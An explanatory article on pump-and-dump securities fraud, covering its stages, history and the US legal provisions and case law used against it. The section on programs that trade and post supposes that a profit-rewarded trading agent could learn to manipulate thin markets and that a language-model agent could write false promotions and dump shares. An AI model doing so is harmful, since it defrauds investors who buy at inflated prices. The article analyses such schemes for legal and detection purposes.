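# Pump-and-dump market manipulation: the US legal test and the difficulty of detecting it when automated agents carry it out

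## What a pump-and-dump is, stage by stage

A pump-and-dump is a securities fraud in which someone acquires a security (a tradable financial claim, most often a company's shares), raises its price with false or exaggerated statements, and sells to the buyers those statements attract. Once the selling starts and the promotion stops, the price usually falls, leaving late buyers with shares worth much less than they paid. The scheme is a kind of market manipulation, which is conduct intended to give other traders a false picture of a security's price, demand or value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, brings civil cases over it, and the Justice Department prosecutes it as a crime.

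Promoters have run such schemes by newspaper, telephone, email and chat group. Software now does much of the trading in financial markets and some of the promoting. Some programs choose their own actions, which makes it harder to say how anyone would find a scheme that no person planned, or whom to hold responsible for it.

### The four stages and the people in them

The organiser first needs cheap shares. According to *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, published by FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms), organisers quietly buy up a large part of the float, the shares available for the public to trade. The SEC's *Fraudulent Stock Promotions* warns that promoters may also have obtained shares privately at very low cost. A large holding gives the organiser something to sell later and leaves fewer shares for other people to sell as the price rises.

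The next stage is promotion. A typical claim is that a technology breakthrough or a major contract is about to become public, and promoters usually press investors to buy at once.

Outsiders then buy the stock, which is a separate stage because the organiser does not control it. Some believe the promoter's claim, but past a certain point the rising price attracts buyers without the promoter's help. FINRA points to momentum investors, who buy a stock because its price is already climbing, even if they never heard the claim, and may go on to recommend it themselves. Washington State DFI, the state's financial regulator, adds that a rising price can feel like proof that the tip was real.

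The organiser sells while the price is still rising. FINRA notes that the price can then crash within seconds, which leaves other holders little chance to sell.

In a hypothetical scheme, an organiser buys 600,000 shares at 50 cents, for $300,000. Promotion lifts the price to $3, but selling that many shares pushes it down, so the organiser sells at an average of $2 and takes in $1.2 million. The price then returns to 50 cents. The organiser has gained $900,000, and the people now holding the shares have together lost the same amount.

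One person can be both organiser and promoter, but often different people do the two jobs. In a Long Island case reported by Newsday, prosecutors alleged that corporate insiders supplied penny stocks at below-market prices and paid two telephone sales rooms to run the schemes.

Besides the organiser, the promoter and the followers, a pump-and-dump involves traders who supply liquidity by standing ready to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy. They may have no part in the plan and still end up holding the shares. Charles Wright, who did this job for American Commercial Alcohol stock on the New York Stock Exchange, described one such case to the senators behind the U.S. Senate report *Stock Exchange Practices* (1934). During a collapse in liquor stocks, he bought 11,000 shares about 11 points below the last sale, and the price then fell another 30 points. The senators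 had limited sympathy for Wright, who had made a profit over the busiest months of trading and had also taken orders from a group that was working the same stock.

### Why the targets are small

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell a security at each price. A trader willing to wait for a chosen price places a limit order, which goes into the book. A trader who wants to trade immediately places a market order, which is filled by the best offer in the book. The book for a heavily traded stock is deep, with enough waiting offers that an order for a thousand shares barely moves the price.

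The same order can move the price a lot in a quiet stock. Harry Moore, a member of the New York Stock Exchange, told the Senate inquiry about an honest order to buy 1,000 shares of an inactive stock at up to $80. The last sale had been at $73, and the book held only a few small lots for sale between $76 and $80. Moore took two days to fill the order and paid $80 for most of the shares. This single customer's purchase had raised the price by nearly a tenth, but the best bid left when Moore finished was $70.

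An organiser wants a stock whose price can rise without much buying. In September 1932 a statistician at the brokerage E. F. Hutton wrote in a confidential memorandum that American Commercial Alcohol was very small and that a few holders kept more than half of its stock, so the price could settle higher "without any large amount of buying." Four days later a partner in the firm took options on the stock (rights to buy it at a fixed price), and the firm began to praise the stock in its market letters, none of which disclosed the options.

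A pump-and-dump is also easier when investors know little about the company. The SEC regards microcap stocks, those of companies usually worth under $250 million in total, as particularly vulnerable because the public often has little information about them. When no analyst follows a company, few people will contradict a false claim about it.

Enforcement records partly fit this picture. Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004), in *Market Manipulation*, observe that the SEC brings its manipulation cases mainly over small and illiquid stocks. But regulators bring cases over only some of the schemes people run, and *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* warns that those cases may not be representative. Over the past several years, FINRA has also seen organisers turn to low-priced stocks on the national exchanges, including some too large to count as microcaps.

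### From stock pools to chat groups

The classic account begins with the stock pools of the 1920s, in which several traders agreed to trade one stock actively under a single manager and share the profits or losses. Senate investigators found that in 1929 members of the New York Stock Exchange managed pools or similar joint accounts in 107 stock issues on the exchange. They believed the usual purpose was to raise the price and then sell to the public. They said a pool manager wanted a favourable moment, a block of stock or an option on one, the appearance of busy trading, and flattering publicity.

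Pools bought publicity from David Lion, who published a stock sheet. He hired newspaper writers and paid a radio speaker $250 a week to promote whichever stock a pool was trading. The pools paid him in options, which brought in about half a million dollars over three years and some 250 operations.

After studying daily prices for 55 of the 107 stocks, Jiang and colleagues rejected the view, held by the senators and most later writers, that the pools deceived the market. The companies were about as large as others in their industries, and their shares traded more readily. Before the pools formed, the shares went untraded on 6.2% of days, against 18.7% for comparable stocks. If the pools had inflated prices, their stocks should have done worse afterwards. Excluding companies that were selling new shares at the time, they matched their industries almost exactly over the following decade. At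 least 12 of the pools also included a director or officer of the company. These findings look more like well-informed buying than manipulation. They are good evidence against the claim that pools in general inflated prices, but an average over 55 stocks can't show that any particular pool was innocent, and later prices don't refute the testimony about paid journalists.

By the 1990s the usual setting was the boiler room, an office full of salespeople making high-pressure calls to strangers. The best-known was Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Applications of Steven P. Sanders* (1998) describes a 1993 share offering in which the firm soon controlled over 95% of the units sold, through its own and its customers' accounts. The violation in that case was overcharging rather than false claims. The SEC separately alleged, in *Commission Issues Order Instituting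 Administrative and Cease and Desist Proceedings* (1997), that five of the firm's former principals had given customers baseless price predictions and bought shares in customers' accounts without permission. Regulators closed the firm in 1996, and its two founders pleaded guilty to securities fraud and money laundering in 1999, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-exec at Stratton Oakmont guilty of fraud*.

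The internet removed the need for a sales force. Morgenson (2000) reported that the SEC had accused Jonathan Lebed, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, of buying nine obscure stocks, praising them in many online messages and selling to the readers, for gains of almost $273,000. In 2013 the SEC and FINRA jointly warned about bulk email used in the same way. Their warning, the SEC's *Don't Trade on Pump-And-Dump Stock Emails*, called such spam the "inbox equivalent of a boiler room sales operation" (quoted in CU Times, *Pump and Dump Scams Prompt SEC Alert*, 2013).

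Pump-and-dumps next spread to chat groups and to cryptocurrency tokens, thousands of which are as obscure as any microcap. *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2019) documents nearly 5,000 pumps, identified by joining pump groups on the messaging platforms Discord and Telegram. For shares, the common pattern today is an advertisement for an "investment club" that leads into a private, encrypted chat. The FBI warned in *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) that some of the other members may be bots or fake accounts, and that complaints mentioning this kind of fraud had risen by at least 300% from 2024. Complaints count only the fraud that victims notice and report, so the number of schemes may have grown by more or less than that. In the FBI's account, people hold the shares and coordinate the promotion, while the bots pose as fellow investors.

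Manipulators have continued to use old methods alongside new ones. The Justice Department describes cold callers on Long Island working a stock scheme between 2014 and 2017.

### Lies, trades and some neighbouring offences

A pump-and-dump, as defined above, is information-based manipulation, in which false or misleading statements move the price. In trade-based manipulation, buying and selling move the price without any false statement. A manipulator with no special knowledge buys heavily, other traders follow because they suspect the manipulator knows something, and the manipulator sells to them. Economists have shown in theory that this can be profitable. It is less clear whether it is often profitable in real markets, and Jiang and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal outside small, illiquid ones.

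Actual schemes mix the two, and some definitions don't require a lie. *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2025) defines the scheme more broadly, as artificially inflating the price of a cheaply bought asset and then selling it. This definition suits token markets, where organisers may simply recruit a crowd to buy together. Other cases fall in between. In June 1933 a pool traded the shares of Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass while much of the public mistakenly believed that the company made bottles, and so expected it to profit from the end of Prohibition. The pool gained from this false belief but, as far as the Senate's account goes, had not needed to spread it.

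Two other practices, spoofing and wash trading, appear in the same cases. Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders see false demand or supply. Wash trading is trading with oneself, so that the record shows activity without any real change of ownership. Either can support a pump, but neither requires a false claim about the company. The SEC's *Social Media and Stock Tip Scams* also distinguishes pump-and-dumps from scalping, which is recommending a stock to drive up its price and then selling as it rises, and from touting, which is promoting a stock without properly disclosing payment for doing so.

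### Programs that trade and programs that post

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets the timing, price and size of each order. Most of it is routine, such as splitting a pension fund's large purchase into small pieces over a day. In the simplest kind, a person writes the rule, such as buying 200 shares if the price drops 2% below its average for the past hour and selling when it recovers. An investigator who obtains the code can infer from the rule what its author wanted. Code that schedules false messages and sells once the price doubles is a written record of the plan.

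A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest numerical reward. Its designer decides what information it receives (prices, the order book, its own holdings), what it can do (buy, sell, wait) and what counts as reward, for instance trading profit, but nobody writes the trading rule. Early in training, the program acts more or less at random. After each action, it adjusts its internal numbers to make rewarded actions more likely in similar circumstances. Over many thousands of rounds, those numbers come to function as a trading rule.

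Suppose heavy buying in a thinly traded stock tends to attract other buyers, and selling to them is profitable. A trading agent rewarded for profit is rewarded for this money like any other, so training can reinforce the whole sequence of buying and then selling, even if the designer never thought of it. There may be no line of code that describes the sequence. Researchers have tested this possibility in simulated markets, which is not the same as finding it in a real one.

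The other kind of program is a language-model agent. A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text in response to text. A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools, such as a brokerage account or a social media account. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction and the latest information, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, feeds back the result, and repeats. The deployer, the person or firm that runs the agent in a market, may have supplied only a goal in ordinary English.

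An agent's tools determine which stages it can carry out. A reinforcement learning agent that can only place orders can manipulate only by trading. A language-model agent that can both trade and post could in principle carry out every stage of a pump-and-dump, including writing the claims.

### What anyone judging a case has to settle

A suspected scheme raises the same four questions whether or not it involves an automated agent. The first is whether it was unlawful. Congress set the basic prohibitions in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and much depends on what the person responsible knew or intended. The second is whether the claims moved the price or it would have risen anyway, as may have happened with many of the 1920s pools. The third is whether an investigator can find the scheme in the records of orders, trades and messages, and tell it apart from honest enthusiasm. The fourth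 is who is responsible: the organiser, the paid promoter, or the deployer of a program that arrived at the scheme by itself.

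## What US law prohibits and what must be proved

None of the statutes that regulators and prosecutors use against pump-and-dump schemes contains the term "pump-and-dump". Cases rely instead on two paragraphs on manipulation, two general bans on securities fraud, a disclosure rule for paid promoters and a criminal fraud statute. Congress wrote most of these provisions to cover a wider range of conduct. A complaint usually cites more than one, because a provision aimed at trading may not cover false statements, and one that does may apply only to people who are themselves buying or selling.

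The burden of proof depends on who brings the case. The SEC and private investors must show that a violation is more likely than not. The Justice Department must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and under most of these provisions it must also show that the defendant acted willfully.

### Section 9, the manipulation statute

Congress passed Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 in response to the stock pools. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains its current wording. Paragraph (a)(1) bans wash trades and matched orders, in which people arrange to buy and sell the same amount at the same time and price so that a stock looks actively traded. The two paragraphs most relevant to a pump-and-dump come later in the section.

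A violation of Section 9(a)(2), which covers trading, has three elements: (1) a person, alone or with others, carries out a series of transactions in a security; (2) the transactions create "actual or apparent active trading" or move the price; and (3) the person's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The person need not make a false statement, and the word "actual" means that the trades can be real.

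Section 9(a)(4) prohibits brokers, dealers and anyone else who is buying or selling a security, or offering to, from making false or misleading statements to induce others to trade it. The statement must concern a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade), and the person making it must have known, or "had reasonable ground to believe", that it was false or misleading. A hired promoter who is not a broker or dealer and does not trade or offer to trade the security is outside this paragraph. Paragraph (a)(5) covers a few such promoters, those whom a seller, buyer, broker or dealer pays to spread word that a price will rise because somebody is trading to push it up. Such tips were common in the days of the pools. A modern promoter is more likely to invent a contract or a medical breakthrough, which (a)(5) doesn't cover.

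Investors can also sue under section 9, though they seldom have. Anyone who "willfully participates" in a violation is liable to people who bought or sold at a price the violation affected. The investor must sue within a year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. The judge may require a guarantee of costs and may order either side to pay the other's legal fees.

Until 2010, paragraphs (a)(2) to (a)(5) of section 9 covered only securities registered on a national securities exchange. This left out the securities where pump-and-dumps are most common, since most penny stocks trade over the counter, through dealers and not on an exchange. Even Nasdaq did not become a registered exchange until 2006. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act of July 2010 extended the paragraphs to securities "not so registered", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

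Even before the 2010 amendment, the general fraud provisions prohibited penny-stock promoters from lying about unlisted stocks. The amendment gave the SEC a more direct charge against someone who trades an over-the-counter stock to induce others to trade it. Previously, the SEC had to argue that such trading was "manipulative" under section 10(b), a word the courts read narrowly. The amendment also let buyers of those stocks sue under section 9, although they face all the obstacles just described.

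### The wider fraud provisions

Section 10(b) of the same 1934 act prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks an SEC rule, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. The relevant rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. Part (a) bans schemes to defraud, part (b) bans untrue statements of material fact and statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out, and part (c) bans any practice that operates as a fraud on someone.

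Rule 10b-5 doesn't require a person who lies about a security to buy or sell it, so the rule covers hired promoters. The Supreme Court created some doubt about promoters who only pass along someone else's words when it held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that a person "makes" a statement only by having ultimate authority over it. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) removed most of that doubt. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, had emailed investors claims that his boss supplied and that he knew were false. The Court held that he hadn't made the statements, but that knowingly sending them could still be a fraudulent scheme.

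Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 uses much of the same wording but applies to fraud in the offer or sale of securities. It does not cover someone who lies only to buy cheaply, but this rarely matters here because a pump-and-dump ends in a sale. Under Section 17(b), anyone who describes a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must disclose the payment and its amount, even if the description is accurate.

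The criminal statute is 18 U.S.C. 1348, which dates from 2002 and carries up to 25 years in prison. It prohibits knowingly carrying out or attempting a scheme to defraud someone in connection with a security, or to obtain money or property by false pretences in connection with buying or selling one. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2025), in *United States v. Constantinescu*, gives the elements as federal courts in Texas apply them: a scheme to defraud, which requires a material misrepresentation meant to obtain something of value, and an intent both to deceive and to cause some harm by deceiving. The statute covers only companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. For the shares of a tiny company that files nothing, prosecutors can use the general wire fraud statute or charge a wilful violation of section 10(b).

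| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that creates active trading or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade | SEC; Justice Department if wilful; investors who traded at an affected price, if wilful |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(4) | A false or misleading material statement by a buyer, seller, broker or dealer | Purpose of inducing others to trade, plus knowledge or reasonable ground to believe the statement was false | Same as 9(a)(2) |
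| Exchange Act 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation, a material lie or half-truth, or a fraudulent scheme | Scienter | SEC; Justice Department if wilful; investors who bought or sold |
| Securities Act 17(a)(1) | A scheme to defraud in the offer or sale of a security | Scienter | SEC; Justice Department if wilful |
| Securities Act 17(a)(2) and (3) | Obtaining money through a material misstatement or half-truth; a practice that operates as a fraud on the buyer | Negligence | SEC; Justice Department if wilful |
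| Securities Act 17(b) | Publicising a security for undisclosed pay from an issuer, underwriter or dealer | None in the wording | SEC; Justice Department if wilful |
| 18 U.S.C. 1348 | A scheme to defraud, or to obtain money by false pretences, involving a reporting company's securities | Knowledge and intent to defraud | Justice Department |

The section 17(a) rows don't list private investors because most federal appeals courts have held that only the government can enforce that section. Private investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, but unlike the SEC, they must prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss.

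### What the defendant has to have known

*Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) held that a plaintiff suing under section 10(b) must prove scienter, which the Supreme Court defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to put money into high-yield escrow accounts that did not exist, and he hid the fraud partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. After his suicide, the customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a competent audit would have found the mail rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditor only of carelessness. The Court held that this was not enough, because words in the statute such as "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" implied intent.

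The Court left open whether recklessness could count, and the federal appeals courts have since held that it can. Under a common definition, a speaker is reckless if they departed from ordinary care in an extreme way and either knew of the danger of misleading investors or must have known because it was so obvious. A promoter who posts that a company has won a contract without checking might be reckless, but one who misread a confusing press release probably isn't.

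*Aaron v. SEC* (1980) is closer to a pump-and-dump. Two salesmen at a New York brokerage promoted the stock of Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, by telling customers that it was about to bring out a small car. The company had no such plan. Its lawyer told Peter Aaron, the salesmen's supervisor, that the claims were false, but Aaron failed to stop them. The Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), as a private plaintiff must, and under section 17(a)(1). Negligence is enough under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3), because their wording concerns what the defendant obtained or what effect a practice had on buyers.

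If the SEC can't show what a seller knew, it can still win by showing that the seller failed to check what a reasonably careful seller would have checked. These standards all assume a person whose knowledge or care a court can examine, so they are harder to apply when the seller is a program.

Between those two cases, the Court narrowed what "manipulative" means. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a company that owned 95% of a lumber business used a Delaware procedure to buy out the remaining shareholders at $150 a share, and they claimed their stock was worth at least $772. The parent company had disclosed the relevant facts, and the Court held that an unfair price was not fraud under section 10(b) when nobody had been deceived. It described "manipulation" as a term of art for practices "such as wash sales, matched orders, or rigged prices" that mislead investors by artificially affecting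 market activity. The case did not involve stock promotion, but it left a difficult question about whether moving a price by trading alone, without deceiving anyone, counts as manipulation.

### When the trades are real

A wash trade is deceptive because the shares' real owner doesn't change. But if someone buys 200,000 shares of a thinly traded stock from real sellers at the full price, only to push the price up, the purchase itself is genuine. Judges have disagreed for decades about whether the buyer's purpose alone can make such a purchase manipulation under section 10(b).

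In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York doubted that buying shares solely to affect their price was a crime. Prosecutors had won a conviction against the trader John Mulheren for buying 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western to raise the price to $45, allegedly as a favour to the speculator Ivan Boesky, who wanted to sell at that price. The court assumed for the sake of argument that such buying was a crime, but overturned the conviction because the evidence was equally consistent with an ordinary investment.

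Ten years later two other appeals courts reached different conclusions. *Markowski v. SEC* (2001) concerned two brokers whose firm had sold the public shares in a small company, then propped up the price by bidding high and buying whatever anyone wanted to sell. The brokers argued that their bids and purchases were all genuine. The court in Washington conceded that it can be hard to tell a manipulator from an over-enthusiastic investor, since both may accumulate stock at prices that few facts support. It upheld the sanctions anyway, reasoning that Congress appeared to have decided in section 9(a)(2) that trading can be illegal "solely because of the actor's purpose".

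In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a person claiming manipulation under section 10(b) had to show that the trader injected inaccurate information into the market or created a false impression of activity. Douglas Colkitt had borrowed from an investment fund under notes that the fund could exchange for shares, and the lower the share price, the more shares the fund received. The fund sold the stocks short, meaning that it sold borrowed shares, which tends to lower prices. Colkitt called this manipulation and refused to honour the exchanges. The court ruled for the fund because real short sales neither injected inaccurate information nor created a false impression of activity.

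In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a federal trial court in New York held that real trades can be manipulation, but that the SEC must prove the defendant would not have made them without the manipulative intent. The SEC alleged that Moises Saba Masri had bought shares of the broadcaster TV Azteca just before the close of trading so that the price would end the day above $5, because he had sold options that would have obliged him to buy a large block of shares if it closed lower. Under the court's test, a buyer who would have made the same trades anyway as an investment would not be liable.

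New York's appeals court moved the same way in *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021). It let investors pursue a manipulation claim over the bank's real purchases of volatility futures because they had plausibly alleged that the bank meant the purchases to ruin the price of notes it had sold them. The Washington court reaffirmed its approach in *Koch v. SEC* (2015), which upheld sanctions against an adviser who bought small bank stocks at the end of the day to raise their closing prices. In September 2026 a New Jersey federal judge ruled that investors could sue the former chief executive of Future FinTech over claims that he manipulated its share price to create an illusion of demand, as reported in Law360's *Ex-Fintech CEO Must Face Investors' Market Manipulation Suit*. The *Colkitt* court covers New Jersey, so the investors will need evidence of a false impression as well as of a bad motive.

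Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a respectable case against punishing purpose alone in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They argued that nobody can reliably observe a trader's purpose, and that trading to move a price tends to lose money because the manipulator's buying raises the price he pays and his selling lowers the price he receives. Every large buyer also knows that the purchase will raise the price. The counterargument is that other investors treat prices and volume as evidence of what somebody thinks the stock is worth, so a trader who buys only to create that evidence misleads them as surely as one who posts a false claim.

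The dispute matters less for a pump-and-dump, because *Colkitt* concerned section 10(b), while section 9(a)(2) expressly covers actual trading done to induce others to trade. Since 2010, section 9(a)(2) has applied to penny stocks too. Its wording fits an organiser who buys to attract followers well, but it fits Masri poorly, because he only needed the price to stay above $5 at the close and had no obvious interest in whether anyone followed him. The harder cases are therefore those where a trader profits from the price itself and doesn't need others to trade. In either kind of case, the SEC still has to prove the purpose, and without messages or a confession, the evidence will usually be a pattern of trades that also has an innocent explanation.

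### Jonathan Lebed

Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey boy who promoted obscure stocks online, was the first teenager the SEC accused of stock fraud. According to the SEC's order, he ran his scheme 11 times between August 1999 and February 2000. Within hours of buying a stock, he promoted it on Yahoo Finance boards under various false names, and he usually sold all his shares within a day. Some mornings he left orders to sell at a chosen price so that the shares would sell while he was at school.

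Lebed's messages contained very little about the companies' business. He predicted that one stock, then selling for less than $2, would be above $20 "very soon". He called others "the next stock to gain 1000%" or "the most undervalued stock ever". His gains on single trades ranged from about $12,000 to almost $74,000.

The SEC charged Lebed under the general fraud provisions, sections 17(a) and 10(b). Section 9(a)(4) would not have applied to stocks that weren't on a registered exchange. In September 2000 he settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreed not to violate those provisions and paid $285,000, which was his gains plus interest. Michael Lewis, who interviewed Lebed and his family for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2001, reported that Lebed still had about half a million dollars from trades that were not part of the case.

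Lebed's defence, as Lewis told it, was that professional analysts talked up stocks all day and nobody charged them. The argument has some force for the sillier messages, because courts often dismiss vague enthusiasm as puffery, talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. It is much weaker as a defence of posting under false names. Hundreds of posts that seemed to come from many different investors misled readers about how many people believed in the stock, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for writing them just after buying and just before selling. The case settled, so no judge decided which of the messages were material.

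### The Atlas Trading case

The same question arose again two decades later, in a case involving far more money. In December 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against eight men connected with Atlas Trading, a stock forum on Discord. The defendants included Edward Constantinescu and Perry "PJ" Matlock. The SEC (2022) filed a parallel civil suit. Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers' Pump-and-Dump Appeal* puts the forum's membership at over 250,000 and the defendants' combined following at nearly 2 million.

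Both agencies said the influencers bought a stock, encouraged followers to buy it by posting price targets or writing that they were buying, holding or adding to their own positions, and secretly sold as the price rose. The SEC accused seven of the men of fraud and the eighth, Daniel Knight, of aiding them, partly by hosting a podcast that presented the others as expert traders. The SEC estimated the profits at about $100 million; the figure in the indictment was $114 million. The stocks traded on exchanges, unlike those of the obscure over-the-counter companies in the older cases.

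Knight pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. Two months later, the SEC (2023) brought partly settled charges against another Atlas Trading figure, Francis Sabo. The other seven criminal defendants asked the court to dismiss the indictment.

The influencers' lawyers based their argument on *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), in which the Supreme Court overturned a builder's conviction for rigging the award of state contracts. Prosecutors had argued that the builder deprived the state of valuable information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court held that the fraud statutes protect money and property, and that information of this kind is neither. The lawyers argued that, similarly, a follower who bought a stock at the market price got the shares they paid for and lacked only the knowledge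 that the influencer was about to sell.

Judge Andrew Hanen agreed and dismissed the indictment in March 2024, shortly before the trial was due to begin. He wrote that the misrepresentations deprived investors "only of accurate information necessary to make discretionary economic decisions", as quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in its account of the case. Two weeks later he refused to suspend the dismissal while prosecutors appealed, finding their argument "not particularly persuasive", according to Law360's *USA v. Constantinescu, et al*. If his reasoning had stood, prosecutors would have found it difficult to use section 1348 against almost any pump-and-dump on a public market, because the victims nearly always receive real shares at the market price.

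In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*, which involved a contractor who won painting work from Pennsylvania's transport department by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged business as a supplier. The contractor argued that the state had suffered no loss. The Court rejected this argument and held that obtaining someone's money through a material lie is fraud even if the victim gets something of equal value in return.

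On October 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for Texas applied that ruling to Atlas Trading and reinstated the indictment. Engelhardt wrote for the three-judge panel that prosecutors had accused the influencers of using false posts to get followers to part with money, not merely of withholding information. It did not matter that the shares were worth the market price when the followers bought them, or that the defendants wanted to profit and had no wish to hurt anyone. The court added that the victims' money need not go directly to the defendants, which matters because a follower who buys on an exchange may well be buying from a stranger.

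The defendants are still presumed innocent. The appeals court did not decide whether any of their posts was false or material, because they conceded on appeal that the indictment adequately alleged deception. Matlock argues in *Case Status*, a page on his own website, that none was. He says securities fraud requires a false statement about the company or the security, while posts such as "holding" or "$10+ IMO" ("in my opinion") are about the speaker, whose plans don't change the value of what a follower buys. According to Matlock, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that someone who publicly calls a stock "worth a ton" and then sells would not face a felony charge.

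Part of this argument is persuasive. A post that only expresses hope about a price is close to the puffery that courts tend to excuse, and a rule that made every bullish post a crime if its author later sold would catch many ordinary traders. The argument is weaker for posts with the word "holding", because whether someone is holding or selling is a fact, and a follower deciding whether to copy an admired trader would very probably want to know it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. The requirement on Matlock's page that the information be about the issuer is not in the Court's wording. If prosecutors can show that particular defendants wrote "holding" or "adding" while they were selling, they have a good answer to him on those posts.

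After the appeal, Judge Hanen withdrew and Judge Alfred Bennett took over the case. According to Matlock, it was pending in Houston with no trial date as of April 2026.

### Five versions of the scheme

Changing one fact at a time in the earlier hypothetical, in which an organiser bought 600,000 shares at 50 cents, makes it easier to see how the provisions fit together.

In the simplest case, the organiser posts that the company has won a large contract, knowing that it hasn't, and sells shares to the buyers the post attracts. A seller who knowingly tells a material lie to induce purchases violates section 9(a)(4), Rule 10b-5 and all of section 17(a). If the company files reports with the SEC, the scheme is also a crime under section 1348. The SEC does not have to prove that any buyer lost money, but a buyer who sues must prove a loss.

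Suppose the organiser sincerely believes a false claim about the contract and then sells. Without intent or recklessness, this does not violate Rule 10b-5, section 17(a)(1) or section 1348. Section 9(a)(4) might still apply if the organiser had good reason to believe the claim was false. The SEC's best option is section 17(a)(2), which requires it to show that the organiser obtained money by means of the untrue statement and was careless in making it. An honest opinion carries less legal risk than an honest mistake of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about the documents for a public share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker hides facts that undercut its basis. Many lower courts have applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

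**A true claim with a hidden plan to sell.** The organiser praises a company's real contract while preparing to sell the shares. Silence about that plan is generally not fraud by itself. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, only over a half-truth. The result therefore depends on what else the post says. Writing only "The company has a new contract" is probably lawful, but adding "and I'm buying more" is misleading if the organiser is selling. Investment advisers owe a duty to their clients, so for them even silence about the plan is legally risky.

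This is scalping, and the SEC can win such cases. According to Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*, a New York federal judge in June 2026 refused a new trial to a penny-stock trader found liable for a $2.5 million scalping scheme, holding that the SEC had plenty of evidence. The case was civil, so the SEC faced a lower burden of proof than the Atlas Trading prosecutors do.

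An organiser may post nothing, buy aggressively for two days and then sell to the people who chase the price. Section 9(a)(2) applies if the purpose of the buying was to draw those people in. Section 10(b) may also apply, more readily in the federal appeals courts in New York and Washington than in the one in Philadelphia. Sections 9(a)(4) and 17(a)(2) do not apply, because both require a statement or a half-truth. It is doubtful that Section 1348 covers real purchases, though it can cover deceptive orders. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction of a trader who used a computer program to place large orders and cancel them within a fraction of a second. The orders themselves were the deception in that case, whereas an order that the organiser wants filled, and pays for, is much harder to describe as deceptive.

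A newsletter writer who owns no shares in a company takes $20,000 to recommend its stock and doesn't disclose the payment. If the money came from the company, an underwriter or a dealer, the writer has violated section 17(b) of the Securities Act, even if everything the newsletter says about the company is true. Payment in shares or options counts the same as cash. If the money came from an ordinary shareholder, section 17(b) may not apply at all, and the SEC would have to argue under Rule 10b-5 that the apparently independent recommendation was a half-truth. Promoters sometimes take their fee through several intermediaries, and an investigator who can't trace it to its source may be unable to use section 17(b), the easiest of the available charges.

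### Crypto tokens

The law described so far applies only if the asset is a security. The SEC now takes the view that many of the tokens pump groups favour are not securities.

In the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* (February 2025), the SEC's corporation finance staff took the position that a typical meme coin is not a security, so neither buyers nor holders "are protected by the federal securities laws". A meme coin is a token based on an internet joke, a character or a trend. The staff applied the Supreme Court's test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), under which an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The staff reasoned that buyers of a typical meme coin don't pool their money to build anything, and that any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment. In the staff's view, promoters who mainly hype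 the coin and get it listed on trading platforms are probably not making the kind of effort that *Howey* requires.

The statement had no legal force and did not cover products labeled meme coins merely to avoid the rules. The Commission itself went further in March 2026, when it issued *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. The release sorts tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. DLA Piper's *SEC and CFTC issue interpretive release on crypto* (2026) explains that meme coins are an example of digital collectibles and are not securities. A token outside the securities category can still become part of an investment contract if its issuer makes certain promises to buyers, and securities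 law then applies to the arrangement.

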